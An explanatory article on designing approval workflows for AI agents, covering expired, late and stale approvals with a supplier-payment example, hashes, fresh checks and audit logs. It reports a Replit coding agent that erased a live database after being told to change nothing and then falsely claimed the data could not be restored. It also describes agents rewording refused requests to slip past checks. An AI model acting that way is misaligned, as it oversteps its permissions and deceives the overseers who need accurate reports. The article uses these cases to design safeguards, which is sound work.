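Cancelling an approval request can trigger the action that needed approval. Gravity Union's *Cancel approval workflows in Power Automate* warns that most flows handle only "Approve" and "Reject", so a cancelled approval may follow either branch. If the condition is "Pay unless the answer is Reject", cancelling the request for the supplier payment would send the payment. In the two-flow design, the clean-up might also start the response flow, because it changes the record that the response flow monitors.

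ServiceNow may have orphaned approvals too. In *Time out using ASK for Approval Due date* (2026), a user set a two-minute timeout and found the approval records still marked "Requested" after it had passed. However, the user's next message suggests that the flow had ignored the timeout and was still waiting.

### A late token in Step Functions

Step Functions doesn't accept late answers. According to AWS's *SendTaskSuccess*, an application that returns a token after the timeout gets a TaskTimedOut error. The approver won't see this error unless the application shows it to her. AWS's sample code emails her "Approve" and "Reject" links, and a developer could easily make the linked page thank her before Step Functions has replied.

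The same error also appears when a task has already closed, perhaps because a colleague answered first. The error alone doesn't show whether the payment expired or went out on Monday, so the application should check its own records before responding to her. If a retry has created a new token, her old link fails even though a newer request is still open, and the page should direct her to that request.

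### When the facts change before the agent acts

An approver can also answer in time but approve something that no longer makes sense. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, where a condition changes after it is checked but before the program acts on it. With approvals, the gap begins when the agent collects the facts for the request, which may be days before the approver reads them.

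*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agents, gives four safeguards for this gap. In its example, an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The request specifies the student, the opening and closing times and the exact questions. It also states two conditions, that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz isn't already public.

1. **A short validity.** The approval expires 15 minutes after the approver gives it.
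2. **A hash.** This is a short string that a program calculates from the details of the action. Changing even one digit produces a different string, so the program can tell whether the action is still the one the approver saw.
3. **A single-use number.** Each approval carries a random number that the program accepts only once, so nobody can use the same approval twice.
4. **A fresh check.** Just before acting, the program looks up the conditions again.

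If one of these fails, the agent has to stop and prepare a new request. The lecture recommends that the program report why it stopped, the current facts and what the agent proposes instead, so the approver doesn't have to work this out herself.

### Approved on day 9

Suppose the company gave the supplier payment a 14-day timeout. On Monday, an employee notices that the supplier has charged too much. The supplier corrects the invoice from 48,000 dollars to 46,500, and the employee pays it by hand. Nobody thinks of the agent's request. On Sunday evening, nine days after the agent sent it, the approver catches up on her email before returning to work and approves the request. The agent sends 48,000 dollars, so the company has paid 94,500 for a debt of 46,500.

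Her answer wasn't late, and most of the safeguards would have let the payment through:

| Safeguard | What it asks | Result on day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute validity | Is the approval recent? | Passes, because she has just given it |
| Hash | Is this the payment she approved? | Passes if the workflow uses the saved request; fails if it rebuilds the payment from the corrected invoice |
| Single-use number | Has the agent used this approval before? | Passes, because the employee paid without it |
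| Fresh check | Does the company still owe this money? | Fails, so the payment stops |

Freezing a request's details protects the approver from a swapped bank account, but it also preserves the old amount. Only a careful fresh check reliably stops the second payment. If the supplier issued the correction under a new invoice number, a program that searches only for the old number will find no payment and treat the invoice as unpaid. The program should also look up the purchase order and check whether the supplier has replaced the invoice.

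The employee might also pay in the second between the check and the transfer. To close that gap, the accounting system has to make every person or program reserve an invoice before paying it, and allow only one reservation per invoice. This works only if employees can't bypass the accounting system by paying through the bank's website.

Duplicates can occur even when nobody pays manually. If a connection drops and the agent sends a second request, the approver may approve both, and both are valid because each has its own single-use number. Jones recommends giving each side effect a fixed key, built from the process, the stage and the action, so that the database rejects a second entry. For payments, the key should include the invoice, because two requests for the same invoice may belong to different processes.

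A crash can also leave an approved payment unmade. The lecture's code uses up the single-use number before it acts, so if the program stops between those two steps, the approval is gone and the supplier has not been paid. That is better than paying twice, but the program should check with the bank whether the payment exists before it requests another approval.

### Long waits and short validity

A busy approver needs days to answer, but the approval should still fit the facts when the agent acts. The longer the agent waits, the more likely those facts are to have changed. If one percent of unpaid invoices changed each day (an invented figure), about one in 10,000 would have changed after 15 minutes, about 3 percent after three days and nearly 9 percent after nine days.

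The company can reconcile the two by setting separate limits for the request and the approval. In the lecture's code, the 15-minute limit on an approval starts when the approver says yes, so a request could wait nine days and still lead to a fresh approval. The last check would then have to cover everything that happened in those nine days.

That check covers only facts a program can look up, so it would miss a purchasing manager's new doubts about the quality of the goods. A request that has waited more than a day or two should therefore show the approver how old its details are and what has changed since. Better still, the employee who pays by hand should withdraw the request at the same time.

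Fifteen minutes is also too short for many business actions. An approval given on Sunday evening would expire before the bank's first transfer on Monday. For the contract that procurement approved on day 12 and finance on day 32, procurement's approval would have expired almost three weeks before anyone could sign. The company could let such approvals stay valid until the action is possible, run the fresh check then, and ask the earlier approvers again only if something relevant has changed.

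The company also has to decide which details are relevant enough to include in the hash. In an example from the lecture, a tool is about to publish grades for 120 people when one score changes. That change clearly needs a new approval. Correcting a typo in an invoice's description probably doesn't, but it would change the hash if the hash included the description. For the supplier payment, the hash should cover the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the invoice.

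### What to tell the agent

An agent should behave differently after an approval request expires than after someone refuses it, even if the company blocks the payment in both cases. An expiry means only that nobody decided, not that somebody considered the action and said no.

Some software treats silence as a refusal. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* describes sample code that rejects a request after 24 hours without an answer. This prevents the action, but an agent told only that the request was rejected might tell a supplier that the company disputes its invoice. An agent that mistook a refusal for silence might ask someone else for approval.

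| Outcome | What the agent should learn | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | Nobody answered, and the payment did not go out | Alert the person responsible; ask again only if the rules allow it |
| Refused | Who said no, and why | Stop, and leave any new attempt to a person |
| Cancelled | Who withdrew the request, and why | Stop, and cancel the steps that relied on it |
| Approved, but the facts have changed | Which condition failed | Prepare a new request, or close the matter if somebody has already paid |

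### Asking again

El Bruno draws the same distinction for repeated questions. His program may ask again after silence or an unreadable answer, but it stops immediately after an explicit "no". For the supplier payment, one repeat to a different person might be reasonable if there is still time before the bank's last transfer. The workflow should close the old request, collect the facts again and then send a new request marked as a second attempt.

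The program around the language model has to enforce the limit on repeated requests, because the model may ignore an instruction such as "ask only once". The UT Austin lecture describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit had repeatedly been told not to change anything. The agent had working credentials for the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies.

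The program also needs to recognise a repeated request that the agent has reworded or slightly changed. Comparing the text won't work, because the agent can describe the same payment in many ways. Comparing hashes also fails if the approver refuses 48,000 dollars and the agent then proposes 47,999, because the hash is different and the request looks new. A refusal should therefore cover every payment for that invoice, including three smaller ones that add up to the same sum, even though an approval should cover only the exact payment.

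El Bruno's sample goes further and denies everything that needs approval for the rest of the user's prompt. An agent that starts whenever an email arrives has no user prompt to set that limit, and the supplier's next reminder would start it again. The program should therefore store the refusal with the invoice and check for it each time the agent starts, until an authorised person removes it.

### Steps that depended on the answer

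The agent may have planned to pay the supplier, mark the invoice as paid and email the supplier a confirmation. When the approval request for the payment expires, the workflow has to deal with the last two steps as well. It should cancel the confirmation email, which would be false. It can park the bookkeeping step, saving it without running it until somebody settles the payment.

Each parked step needs its own deadline and owner, or it will stall as the request did. The workflow should also release anything it reserved for the payment, such as money set aside in a budget. If the employee later pays by hand, the bookkeeping step must record the 46,500 dollars she paid, not the 48,000 in the agent's plan.

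Parking shouldn't allow a late answer to restart the process. Jones recommends testing this by cancelling a process and then having an approver respond. The response should only produce a log entry and a message to the approver.

### Reconstructing silence from the log

Months later, an auditor may ask why the payment did not go out, or why it did. An approval leaves a name and a time, but silence leaves nothing unless the software records each step of the wait. If the company had followed the Monday schedule with its two further approvers, the log could look like this:

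| Time | Event | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Request sent | Payment details and their hash, approver, deadline, whether delivery succeeded |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Reminder sent | Recipient and channel |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Escalated | Second person, and the reason |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Escalated | Third person, and the reason |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | Expired | Payment blocked, and the rule that blocked it |
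| Monday, 2 p.m. | Paid by hand | Employee, invoice and amount |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | Late approval | Approver, that it had no effect, and what the software told her |

The entry needs to include the rule's version and its place in the settings, because an administrator may change the rule later. In HiveMQ, for example, an entry containing only "timed out" wouldn't show which of the four levels of settings applied.

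The platforms' own records cover part of this. According to AWS, Step Functions adds a TaskTimedOut entry to a run's history. Blackledge's *Handling Step Function Task Tokens failures with CDK* recommends logging details of the run along with the error. AWS doesn't say whether the history also shows a late answer, so the approval application should log it. Microsoft's approval table has columns for the due, expiry and completion dates but none for reminders, and Power Automate doesn't keep its run history long enough to serve as a record of them.

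Cleaning up an orphaned approval can also make the record wrong. HubSite 365's method marks a timed-out request as "Canceled", which makes it look as if someone withdrew it. Microsoft's approvals API has no "expired" state, so the company should write "Expired" in its own record before the clean-up runs.

The software should write these entries, not the agent. After the agent on Replit erased the database, it falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The lecture recommends a receipt that compares what the agent was supposed to do with what happened outside it, such as the transfer shown in the bank's records. The company can also search the log daily for requests with a sent time but no outcome, which would find stalled requests before an auditor does.
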